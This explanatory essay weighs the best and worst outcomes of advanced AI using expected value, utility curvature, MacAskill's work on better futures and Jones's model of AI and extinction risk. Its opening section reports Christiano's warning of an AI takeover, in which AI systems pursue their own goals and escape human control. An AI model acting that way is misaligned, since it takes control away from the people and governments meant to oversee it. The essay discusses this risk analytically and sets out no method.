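# Weighing the best and worst outcomes of advanced AI: asymmetric payoffs and strategy

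## What are the upside and downside tails, and what choice do they pose?

In the debate over its long-run effects, advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means systems that match or outdo people at most intellectual work. People who build and study such systems expect an unusually wide range of possible outcomes. The upside tail is the extremely good end of that range, which includes cures for most major diseases and economic growth far beyond anything on record. The downside tail is the extremely bad end, which includes human extinction and the permanent loss of control over the future to machines. Nobody knows how probable either tail is, yet a company or government that chooses a strategy for AI weighs one against the other, if only by default.

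Informed people stress different tails, and Paul Christiano stresses the downside. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", *'Sock puppets'* reports (Field, 2026). Christiano helped to devise the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and in September he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, according to *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026). *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and even a president trying to stop them would have no more success than a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He puts the chance of a takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). In the interview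 *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives a one in three chance that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) strong enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. This higher figure is only about what AI could do, not whether it would take over.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, emphasizes the benefits. He told Politico that people should accept "some bad things happening" in return for what AI brings them, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*. He also said in the interview that people will do "orders of magnitude more" good than harm with AI, as quoted by Tangermann (2026) in *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*. Altman would accept hacks, scams and misuse, but he excluded a serious loss of control. His trade of ordinary harms for large gains therefore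 leaves out the downside tail. He and Christiano agree that a takeover would be intolerable, but they differ on what they think most needs saying.

### Three decisions

Developers and governments face both the upside and downside tails when they decide how fast to develop more capable systems, whether to release a model's weights openly, and whether to deploy in stages.

A faster pace brings the benefits forward and may keep careful developers in the lead, but it leaves less time to find faults. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that refusing to build it would forfeit such benefits or hand the technology to authoritarian powers. He also thinks that building too fast is reckless. He is particularly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI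 systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, until progress is too fast for anyone to understand or control. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day wait before using any new top model to improve later ones, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

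A model has open weights when anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. Open release spreads the benefits beyond a few companies and makes it harder for any one of them to dominate. But nobody can recall the copies, and users can train away the developer's safeguards. According to Stanciuc, Altman told Politico that letting one laboratory hold AI and share out the gains would be "a completely unacceptable trade-off". He was talking about access in general and did not commit to publishing weights. If concentrated power is one way the future could go badly, openness may reduce that danger while increasing the danger of misuse, so its net effect on the downside tail is unclear.

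Staged deployment means releasing a system in steps, each conditional on the results of the last. A single general release delivers the whole benefit at once, but any serious flaw also appears everywhere at once. OpenAI has proposed a similar approach to development, in which a developer would have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on learning technology, criticizes the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point as long as the developer alone decides what counts as sufficient.

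In each case the bolder choice may make both extremes more likely and the middle less likely, because both extremes come from greater capability. A system able to redesign medicine could also do enormous damage if its goals were wrong or its user malicious, so Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects both "great good *and* great ill" from AI. People who fear that AI will cause human extinction have told the journalist Matthew Yglesias to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, explains that they share the optimists' premise that AI will transform the world.

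### Expected value, heavy tails and curved payoffs

The expected value of a choice is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a 10% chance of paying 100, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 10. This is the average payout over many such tickets, not an amount that any single ticket pays.

Forecasts of economic growth illustrate the upside tail. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) call 4–5% a year a reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, and they consider even that massive. They compare it with the predictions of AI insiders: 10–15% from Amodei, 30% or more from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, and economic doublings, which would mean 100% if they came yearly, from the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas. Moll and Imas think growth much above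 10% is extremely unlikely in that period, because it depends on slow economic adjustments as well as on what the technology can do. In their view, the insiders' figures are in the upside tail.

An unlikely outcome can account for most of an average. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 99% chance of ten years' growth at 4.5% and a 1% chance that the economy doubles every year for ten years. Output would grow by a factor of about 1.55 in the first case and 1,024 in the second. The expected multiple is 0.99 × 1.55 + 0.01 × 1,024, or about 11.8, and the 1% case contributes about 87% of it. A distribution has a heavy tail when extreme outcomes are likely enough to make up much of the average, as they do here. Planning by expected value would then mean planning mostly for the 1% case, even though it probably won't happen.

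Output differs from benefit, though. A utility function sets how much each outcome counts in a decision. One simple function counts doublings, so that going from 1 to 2 is worth as much as going from 512 to 1,024. With the same probabilities and growth rates as before, the extreme case scores 10 and the baseline about 0.63. The extreme case, with its 1% chance, now contributes only about a seventh of the expected total.

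A payoff is convex if a favourable change adds more to it than an equally large unfavourable change takes away, and concave if the reverse is true. Suppose a firm is worth 100 and owes its lenders 100. If its value stays the same, the lenders get 100 and the shareholders get nothing. Now suppose its value is equally likely to move to 120 or 80. The shareholders get 20 or nothing, an average of 10, so variation helps them and their payoff is convex. The lenders get 100 or 80, an average of 90, so variation hurts them and their payoff is concave.

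Some of the people Yglesias knows who are worried about AI recommend call options on stock indices, which give the right to buy at a fixed price well above today's. The payoff is convex because the buyer can lose only the price of the option but gains without limit if the market soars. This fits their beliefs as a private investment, but it would be a poor model for public policy. Governments have to take extinction into account, while investors can disregard it because no portfolio would pay out afterward.

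### A running example

In a simple example with invented numbers, a decision maker can develop AI fast or slowly. There are three possible outcomes: an ordinary good one worth 10, a best one worth K, and a worst one with a loss of L.

| | Worst (−L) | Ordinary (10) | Best (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Slow | 5% | 90% | 5% |

The expected values are:

- Fast: 0.10K + 0.80 × 10 − 0.10L = 8 + 0.10(K − L)
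- Slow: 0.05K + 0.90 × 10 − 0.05L = 9 + 0.05(K − L)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 0.05(K − L) − 1. Fast development therefore has the higher expected value when the best outcome's value (K) exceeds the worst outcome's loss (L) by more than 20, and otherwise slow development does at least as well. The threshold is 20 because going fast takes ten percentage points of probability from the ordinary outcome, which is worth 10, and gives five to each extreme. The rise from ordinary to best (K − 10) therefore has to be larger than the fall from ordinary to worst (L + 10).

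If K is 100 and L is 50, fast scores 13 and slow scores 11.5. If L rises to 100, fast drops to 8 and slow to 9. The choice therefore depends on the difference between K and L, not on the size of either alone. When both are huge, that difference becomes very hard to judge. If K is 1,000,000, fast wins by 4,999 when L is 900,000 and loses by 5,001 when L is 1,100,000. The ordinary outcome now barely affects the result, and two people whose estimates of the worst case differ by less than a quarter can strongly favor opposite choices.

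The comparison depends on how much the pace changes the probability of the worst outcome, and on how bad that outcome is relative to how good the best one is. Most public statements about AI risk do not give these quantities. Christiano's figures are probabilities, and someone persuaded by them might raise the probability of the worst outcome by ten points at either pace, to 20% for fast and 15% for slow, and lower the probability of the ordinary outcome by the same amount. Both expected values would fall, but the gap between them would still be 0.05(K − L) − 1, so the change would not help in choosing a pace. Altman's "orders of magnitude" is closer to a claim about relative size, but it concerns everyday uses and misuses, so it gives no estimate of K or L.

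K and L count at face value here. A utility function that gives less weight to very large gains would shrink K, and a bounded one would cap it.

### Two weak assumptions

The example assumes that speed raises the chance of the best outcome, which is far from obvious. Amodei argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on making the models safe. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that is much too short and wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Amodei and Lifland disagree about the length of the delay, but neither argument implies that delay makes the best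 futures less likely. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) goes further with the slogan "slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", which implies that a slower pace now would make AI progress faster overall.

Suppose that slow development kept the full 10% chance of the best outcome, with a 5% chance of the worst and an 85% chance of the ordinary one. Slow development would then be better however large K was, because speed would only add five percentage points to the chance of the worst outcome. In general, if speed adds a probability *a* to the best outcome and *b* to the worst, fast development is better only when *a*(K − 10) exceeds *b*(L + 10). If speed added one percentage point to the chance of the best outcome and five to the chance of the worst, K would have to exceed 5L + 60.

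If careful developers slow down and careless ones do not, however, the best outcome could become less likely and the worst more likely. Delay also harms people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In a passage that Clark quotes in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 445*, Bostrom describes the choice as one between "different risky trajectories", with no risk-free baseline. On that view, the slow row of the table should include the dangers of delay as well as a lower level of the fast row's dangers.

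The example also treats the choice as a single gamble with fixed odds. Amodei rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice", arguing that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology. People can also change course along the way. Bostrom, again as quoted by Clark, advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards the capability and then being ready to slow down in the last and most dangerous stretch, when people know more about the remaining problems.

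Suppose fast developers get a warning in half of the cases heading for the worst outcome, and that flexibility lets them stop and settle for the ordinary one. Their chance of disaster falls from 10% to 5%, the same as for slow development, and their chance of the best outcome stays at 10%. Fast development is then the better choice whenever K is greater than 10, meaning whenever the best outcome is better than the ordinary one.

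This depends on being able to stop, and Christiano doubts that laboratories can currently count on that. In Patel's summary of his argument, if China stole a superintelligence during a rapid acceleration, the laboratories could no longer slow down, even if they saw their own models going wrong. Christiano wants them to pause work on better algorithms until they have secured their weights and research secrets.

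## How good could the best futures be, and how bad the worst?

K and L need a common scale, which gambles can supply. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) sets the value of human extinction at 0 and that of a best feasible future at 1. Extinction means that people die out and leave no successors of moral worth. A best feasible future is one that humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of the possibilities. Any other future has value *p* if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a chance *p* of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. For example, a future as good as a 30% chance of the best and a 70% chance of extinction is worth 0.3. A near-best future, or "eutopia", is worth at least 0.9, and a mostly-great one at least 0.5.

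In the *Better Futures* essay series, MacAskill (2025) thinks humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century, but he expects a future in which it survives to be worth less than a tenth of the best feasible one. If the figures were exactly 80% and 10%, removing every risk to survival would add 2% of the best feasible value (0.2 × 0.1), while making the future ideal whenever humanity survives would add 72% (0.8 × 0.9).

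In the running example the ordinary outcome is worth 10, so if it is a tenth as good as the best, K is 100. If the worst outcome is extinction, L is 0. Moving one percentage point of probability from the ordinary outcome to the best then offsets moving nine points from the ordinary outcome to extinction. If the ordinary outcome were 80% as good as the best, K would be 12.5, and it would take four points moved to the best outcome to offset one point moved to extinction. Two people can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about speed, because they disagree about how much worse an ordinary good future is than the best one.

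Moorhouse and MacAskill do not conclude that anyone should take such gambles. A gamble can have more value than a sure thing and still be wrong to choose, for example because it imposes large risks on other people.

### How one error can lose most of the value

Most people's idea of a very good future resembles what Moorhouse and MacAskill call common-sense utopia. In it, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all very happy and free to live almost as they like. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little.

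They answer that such a world could contain a grave moral error that its inhabitants never notice. Suppose it also contains vast numbers of digital minds whose lives can go well or badly. If people own them as they own software today, most of the possible value may be lost. If the digital minds get full voting rights, they may soon outvote everyone else, which would be a disaster if human values have some special importance. Or suppose people fill the world with machines that feel constant bliss but have no friendships and understand nothing. That future is close to ideal if only experience matters, but nearly worthless if knowledge and friendship matter too. History gives this worry some support. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or brutal punishment, and often even the victims did not see that these were wrong.

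Moorhouse and MacAskill model the value of a future as the product of its scores on each important factor, such as happiness, freedom or diversity. Each score is between 0 and 1. A future that scores 0.7 on each of ten independent factors achieves about 3% of the maximum value (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). To reach 90%, it would need about 0.99 on every factor. A single very low score can also make the product small. In one of their examples, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is about 0.02, almost entirely because of the 0.03.

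They also try a version with five factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average future is then worth about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth only 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48.

Much of this depends on the factors being independent. In the five-factor version, only about one future in 1,300 has a product above 0.5. If each society did equally well on all five factors, about one in eight would. The true share is presumably somewhere in between, since a society that reasons well about animals may also reason well about digital minds. No one knows how many factors there are, or whether more of one can make up for less of another. The model is useful for explaining how a pleasant future could fall far short of the best, but it doesn't estimate how far short ours will fall.

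### Fussy and easygoing views

Whether near-best futures are a narrow target also depends on one's view of value. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view "fussy" if it implies that mostly-great futures are very unlikely, with a chance of perhaps less than 1%, assuming humanity survives and nobody tries harder than today to bring about the very best outcomes. An "easygoing" view implies that such futures are common.

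Some views set no upper limit on value. The most plausible of these, they argue, are linear, which means that twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, is the standard example. On linear views, a future must use most of the resources within reach to achieve most of the possible value. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. How the resources are used probably matters just as much. If the best way of turning matter and energy into value is far better than nearly all the others, then most resources have to go to almost exactly that use. Common-sense utopia, confined to one solar system, is worth practically nothing by this measure.

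If value has a ceiling, more galaxies or better uses of them add little once a future is close to it. But the ceiling may apply to the value of the whole universe, which may contain a vast number of alien civilizations. In that case, humanity's contribution is a tiny part of the total, and value is nearly linear over such a small range, as any smooth curve would be. A view with this kind of ceiling therefore works like a linear one in practice.

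The ceiling could instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes. How futures rank can then depend on how goods and bads combine. Suppose *x* units of good are worth *x*/(1 + *x*), which can never reach 1, and *x* units of bad are worth −*x*/(1 + *x*). Compare a mixed future that has 10 units of good and 1 of bad with a clean future that has 5 of good and none of bad. If we subtract the bads from the goods before applying the curve, the mixed future has 9 net units and scores 0.90, higher than the clean future's 0.83. If we apply the curve to goods and bads separately, the mixed future scores 0.91 − 0.50, or 0.41, well below the clean future's 0.83.

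Moorhouse and MacAskill find separate scoring more natural, but it produces a new kind of fussiness. If one solar system of happy people gets a future halfway to the ceiling, the same amount of misery gets it halfway to the floor. A civilization spread over the 10²² stars within reach would then fail to be mostly great if just one part in 10²² of it were used for bad ends.

Subtracting first does give an easygoing view, but it has an odd result when good and bad nearly cancel out. If a future contained millions of galaxies of suffering that exactly cancelled out an even larger quantity of happiness, it would be worth no more than extinction, yet adding one happy solar system would make it mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are a small and not very plausible share of the possible views.

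The structural argument may be right, but the case for an easygoing view rests instead on the judgement that common-sense utopia is worth more than a gamble between a slim chance of something grander and extinction. Most people would make that judgement with some confidence. Someone who trusts it more than the principles about aggregation can reasonably accept that their view gives an odd result in a universe of perfectly balanced galaxies.

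### Are futures either excellent or nearly worthless?

If nearly every future in which humanity survives were about equally good, a strategist could ignore differences in quality and work only on survival. Bostrom recommends something close to this in his Maxipok principle, which holds that people acting for the impartial good should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He had earlier argued in "Astronomical Waste" that total utilitarians should prioritize reducing existential risk.

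In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue against the Maxipok principle with an imagined case in which terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of human extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasts. Under Maxipok, people should set up that government.

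The arithmetic goes the other way. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and V the average value of the future if humanity avoids it, with catastrophe counting as zero. An action that moves these from P₀ and V₀ to P₁ and V₁ changes expected value by:

(P₁ − P₀)V₀ + P₁(V₁ − V₀)

The world government raises P from 0.99 to 1 and lowers V from 1 to 0.95. The survival term is +0.01 and the quality term is −0.05, for a total loss of 0.04.

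Maxipok would still be a safe guide if no action could change the quality term much. That would follow from what MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy, the view that futures cluster either near zero or at some very high value, with little in between, and that nothing people do can move a future outside those two clusters. They consider three defences of this view.

One defence is that once societies are good enough, they keep improving until they are nearly ideal, so a civilization able to achieve 1% of the possible value would eventually achieve 90%. MacAskill and Assadi give the counterexample of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or deliberately avoid learning it. A subtler version of the defence is that very rich people will run out of selfish uses for money and spend nearly all of it on moral aims. But their moral aims may be mistaken, and some selfish wants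 have no limit. For example, if many people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all.

Another defence is that value has a low ceiling, so almost every surviving future would be near the top. The ceiling would have to be low enough for most futures to approach it, but higher than the value of the present world. MacAskill and Assadi also think there is no matching limit on how bad a future can be. Bad futures would then be spread over an enormous range below zero, so avoiding extinction would not be enough to ensure a good result.

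The remaining defence of Dichotomy is that the best use of resources is at least a thousand times better than almost any other likely use, so a future that doesn't adopt it is comparatively worthless. The evidence is mixed. In one survey, over half of the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as the next, which suggests a heavy tail. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there are signs that pleasure does too. Few people would give up ten years at their own best for a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9% chance of ten neutral years. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about the claim, but argue that even if true it would not establish Dichotomy, because different groups may divide up the resources of space. If people committed to the best use controlled 30%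 of those resources, the future would be worth about 30% of the maximum, and its value would change smoothly with their share.

Readers of *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of the paper, raised several objections. One pointed out that Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb, which a single counterexample cannot refute. The same reader proposed a weaker Dichotomy, in which most events that lock in a less than ideal future leave the world with under 10% of its potential value. Those events would then count as existential catastrophes, so Maxipok would already cover them. A second reader argued that if thousands of groups divide up space, their successes and failures will average out, so the total value will be hard to change except by preventing extinction beforehand. A third thought rival governments could agree to avoid ending the world far more easily than they could agree on which values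 to lock in.

The weaker Dichotomy makes Maxipok defensible but broadens what it requires. If a bad rule about digital minds can be an existential catastrophe, people who follow Maxipok have to work on such rules too, and much of the practical disagreement disappears. In the ten-factor example, raising one factor from 0.7 to 1 increases the value of the future by 43%, whereas eliminating a 20% risk of extinction increases its expected value by 25%. But these figures assume that both efforts succeed completely, and MacAskill admits that the difficulty of making progress on quality is the strongest argument against his position.

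### Existential hope

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, had already questioned all-or-nothing definitions of catastrophe. They imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. If people do escape, the loss was not permanent, yet a definition of existential catastrophe should obviously include the takeover. They therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Under this definition, the takeover is one existential catastrophe, and losing the remaining chance of escape would be another.

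The definition also works in reverse, since expected value rises sharply if humanity escapes. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an existential eucatastrophe, after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. The origin of life was probably one. They call the chance of such an event existential hope, and they associate it with efforts to steer towards a world that is well prepared for whatever comes, rather than with efforts to avert particular threats.

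In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves describes the inverse of existential catastrophes as events that are as good as those catastrophes are bad. On MacAskill's illustrative figures, the expected value of the future is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best feasible value. Extinction would lose those 8 points. Raising the expected value to 16% would be a gain of the same size, and guaranteeing a near-best future would be a gain about ten times as large. A heavy upside tail can therefore contain changes much bigger than extinction. The same may be true of the downside tail if some futures are worth less than nothing. The expected value could then be close to zero or negative, and "a large fraction" of it would no longer be a sensible measure of catastrophe.

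### Futures worse than extinction

The product model cannot represent futures worse than extinction. It multiplies numbers between 0 and 1, so its lowest possible score is 0, which is equivalent to extinction. Yet a civilization could spread animal suffering to other planets, or create digital minds and torment them, and most people would prefer an empty universe to either. Allowing negative factors would not fix the model, because two negative factors would multiply to a positive one. Goods and bads need separate totals. MacAskill acknowledges that risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks) might be the top priority on some values, but he set out to study how good futures could be made better. His model may be useful for thinking about K, but not L.

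MacAskill and Assadi imagine an "infernotopia" in which the whole solar system supports a huge number of beings in excruciating pain. Someone could leave it alone or use a risky technology that would either end the civilization painlessly or make the infernotopia ten times as large. They find it plausible that the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of enlarging the infernotopia is below 10%, as it would be if ten times as much suffering were ten times as bad. But making a utopia ten times as large does not seem to make it nearly ten times as good. This contrast is the main reason for thinking that there may be a limit to how good a future can be but no limit to how bad.

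The combination implies that, if a common-sense utopia is already nearly as good as a future can be, a future in which all 10²² reachable star systems were devoted to misery would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Any chance of it above one in 10²² would make human survival bad on average. Moorhouse and MacAskill count this against such views, since the most plausible easygoing view turns out to be unusually likely to favour extinction.

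### Is the worst as bad as the best is good?

Suffering-focused authors think that preventing misery matters more than creating happiness, and negative utilitarians among them may give happiness no weight. The philosopher Toby Ord criticized negative utilitarianism in an influential 2013 essay. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* accuses him of making misleading claims about the theory and about the philosopher Karl Popper. Knutsson rejects the familiar story that population ethics is full of paradoxes but that creating enormous happy populations is still paramount. He thinks the subject is not especially difficult and that philosophers published largely correct answers long ago.

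MacAskill and Assadi suggest an evolutionary reason why pain seems so much stronger than pleasure. A predator can end an animal's chances of reproducing within minutes, but nothing can improve those chances as much in so short a time. Evolution therefore made it easy to feel terrible pain and hard to feel equally intense joy. Minds with a different origin might be able to feel joy as intense as their worst pain. If so, human experience is a poor guide to the limits of pleasure and pain, although the argument only shows that such symmetry is possible.

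MacAskill estimates, allowing for moral uncertainty, that bads deserve about four to ten times as much weight as comparable goods. He still suspects, though he is far from certain, that pursuing the upside is generally the higher priority, because he expects people to create bads less often than they miss opportunities for good, and because s-risks are hard to reduce.

People disagree about the probability of very bad futures as much as about their weight. One reader of *Against Maxipok* doubted that the future would contain vast numbers of lives not worth living, since people who preferred death could choose it. The reader made an exception for suffering created deliberately as a threat. But farmed animals have no such choice, and digital minds might not either if their owners control when they run. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that tens of billions of farmed animals already live in misery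 each year, which may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the last few centuries. A participant in *Discussion Thread*, part of an online debate about existential choices, thought the value of a surviving civilization was positive but "not robustly so". The main argument for optimism was that spreading happiness to the stars should be little harder than just spreading, and the participant found the historical record ambiguous. That seems about right, since few people want to create suffering for its own sake, but much of it has been a side effect of things they do want.

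A floor on how bad a future can be would keep the worst futures from dominating every calculation, but it could also make additional suffering count for almost nothing. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) proposes a ceiling on how good a world can be, because near-copies of the same good experience add less and less value. The view could treat suffering the same way, perhaps with a floor deeper than the ceiling is high. Then, in a universe that already contained enough suffering, a trillion more miserable lives of a similar kind would make almost no difference, and creating one barely happy life could justify adding them. Forethought calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and considers very bad worlds the strongest objection to its own view.

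In the running example, L should be an average over the possible catastrophes. Suppose K is 100, extinction is worth 0, and a future of suffering is as bad as the best future is good, so it is worth −100. Fast development then has the higher expected value if such futures make up less than 80% of catastrophes. With MacAskill's lower weight of four, which puts the suffering future at −400, the limit falls to 20%. With a weight of ten, it is 8%. Someone who weights suffering this heavily can still favour speed if they think catastrophe almost always means extinction, but not if they expect one catastrophe in ten to be a future of suffering.

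### When the views themselves are uncertain

Few people are sure which of these views is right, so Moorhouse and MacAskill consider someone who divides their confidence equally between three of them. Their illustrative values are:

| View of value | Worst feasible future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling or floor | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
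| Ceiling and floor | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Ceiling only | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

This person has to choose between a cautious option and a bold one. The cautious option gives a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The bold option gives a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. For simplicity, eutopia here means the best feasible future and dystopia means the worst.

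Averaging each column gives common-sense utopia a value of about 0.53 and dystopia about −3,334. The cautious option then scores about 0.53 and the bold one about −333, far worse than certain extinction. But this average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three views, which none of the views requires.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also try matching the views where they seem to agree. Suffering adds up in the same way on the view with no ceiling or floor as on the view with only a ceiling, so the worst future should have the same value on both. This means multiplying every value in the first row by 10,000, so the best future in that row is worth 10,000. The bold option then averages about 1,667 and the cautious one about 167. Another method, which gives each view the same spread of values across outcomes, puts the cautious option slightly ahead. Moorhouse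 and MacAskill draw no firm conclusion about which option is better, but they think that on the more plausible methods the unbounded view should have the most influence over choices among futures better than extinction.

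## How does the shape of the utility function decide which tail matters more?

So far K has counted at face value, even though extra wealth does less for the rich than for the poor. The Stanford economist Charles Jones accounts for this in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), where he asks how much extinction risk would be worth taking for the economic growth that AI might bring. A one-in-three chance of extinction can be acceptable if utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, but even 5% is too much if utility flattens somewhat faster.

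### When to switch off the AI

In Jones's simplest model, people can run a powerful AI for T years. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and there is a probability δ each year that everyone dies. Consumption ends up at c = c₀e^(gT), where c₀ is today's level, and the probability of survival is e^(−δT). Jones sets the utility of being dead at 0. For simplicity, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and survivors then consume the same amount for ever. If u(c) is the utility of a year at consumption c, expected utility is proportional to:

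e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The size of the population and the discount rate multiply gains and losses alike, so they don't affect the choice.

Running the AI slightly longer brings a benefit of g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. The cost is δ × u(c), because with probability δ everyone loses everything. A planner who maximizes expected utility stops when the two are equal, which means when:

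u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000. If AI brings 10% growth at a 1% annual risk, g/δ is 10, so the planner should run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption.

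How long that takes depends on the utility function. Jones uses constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), a standard family of functions in economics:

- u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), if γ is not 1
- u(c) = ū + log c, if γ is 1

With a larger γ, extra consumption loses value faster. When consumption doubles, the value of another dollar falls by half if γ is 1 and by three quarters if γ is 2. The constant ū sets how good it is to be alive at all. Without it, any γ above 1 would make utility negative at every level of consumption, so death would always be better than life.

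When γ is above 1, ū is also a ceiling on the utility of a year of life. If γ is 2, the formula becomes ū − 1/c. If today's consumption is set to 1, ū has to be 7 to give a year of life its value of 6. Ten times the consumption raises that value to 6.9, and infinite consumption raises it to 7. Log utility also starts at 6 but has no ceiling, since each tenfold rise in consumption adds another 2.3.

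With 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, Jones gets these results:

| γ | Consumption when the AI stops | Years of running it | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

In the log case, 6 + log c reaches 10 when c is e⁴, or about 55. A 67% chance of a life worth 10 has an expected value of 6.7, which beats a certain 6. If γ is 2, the same 40-year gamble offers a 67% chance of a life worth 6.98. Its expected value is about 4.7, so the planner prefers no AI at all.

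At a 2% annual risk, g/δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner stops at once for every γ in the table. Jones admits that he made up both risk rates and that the real uncertainty surely spans both. Someone with log utility could therefore switch from choosing 40 years of AI to choosing none because of a difference in δ that nobody can measure.

Income also matters, and Jones concludes that poor people have more reason than rich people to accept such gambles. With γ at 2 and the same ū, a person who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 times their own consumption. At a 2% annual risk, they would want to run the AI until their consumption reached 86% of today's American average, while the average American would want it off immediately.

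### Infinite wealth under a ceiling

In Jones's richer model, society either adopts AI permanently or never does. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year, but adoption brings a one-time chance at the start that everyone dies. The risk cutoff is the highest such chance at which adopting AI is still worthwhile.

Jones discounts future welfare at an effective 2% a year, half of it for mortality. When γ is 2, a life at the utility ceiling of 7 would therefore be worth 7/0.02, or 350. Ordinary growth falls short by 25, which leaves 325, and 10% growth falls short by about 8, which leaves about 342. The cutoff is 1 − 325/342, or about 4.9%. Infinite consumption from the first day would be worth the full 350, but would raise the cutoff only to 7.1%.

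| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Jones told Stanford GSB Insights (2024) that 10% annual growth would be "just as good as a singularity", the imagined point at which growth becomes infinite. That is nearly true if utility has a ceiling, as it does when γ is above 1, but not with log utility (γ = 1). If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption gives infinite utility, so any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking to get it. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that a large literature in economics uses values of γ above 1.

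A heavy upside tail in consumption therefore matters a great deal at γ = 1 and very little at γ = 2, even though the assumptions about AI are the same in both rows. At γ = 2, the planner already has most of the utility that consumption can provide.

### Why longer lives count for so much

An AI that could deliver 10% growth might well cure cancer and heart disease too. Jones supposes that it halves mortality, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With γ at 3, the cutoff for 10% growth then rises from 1.9% to 26.5%.

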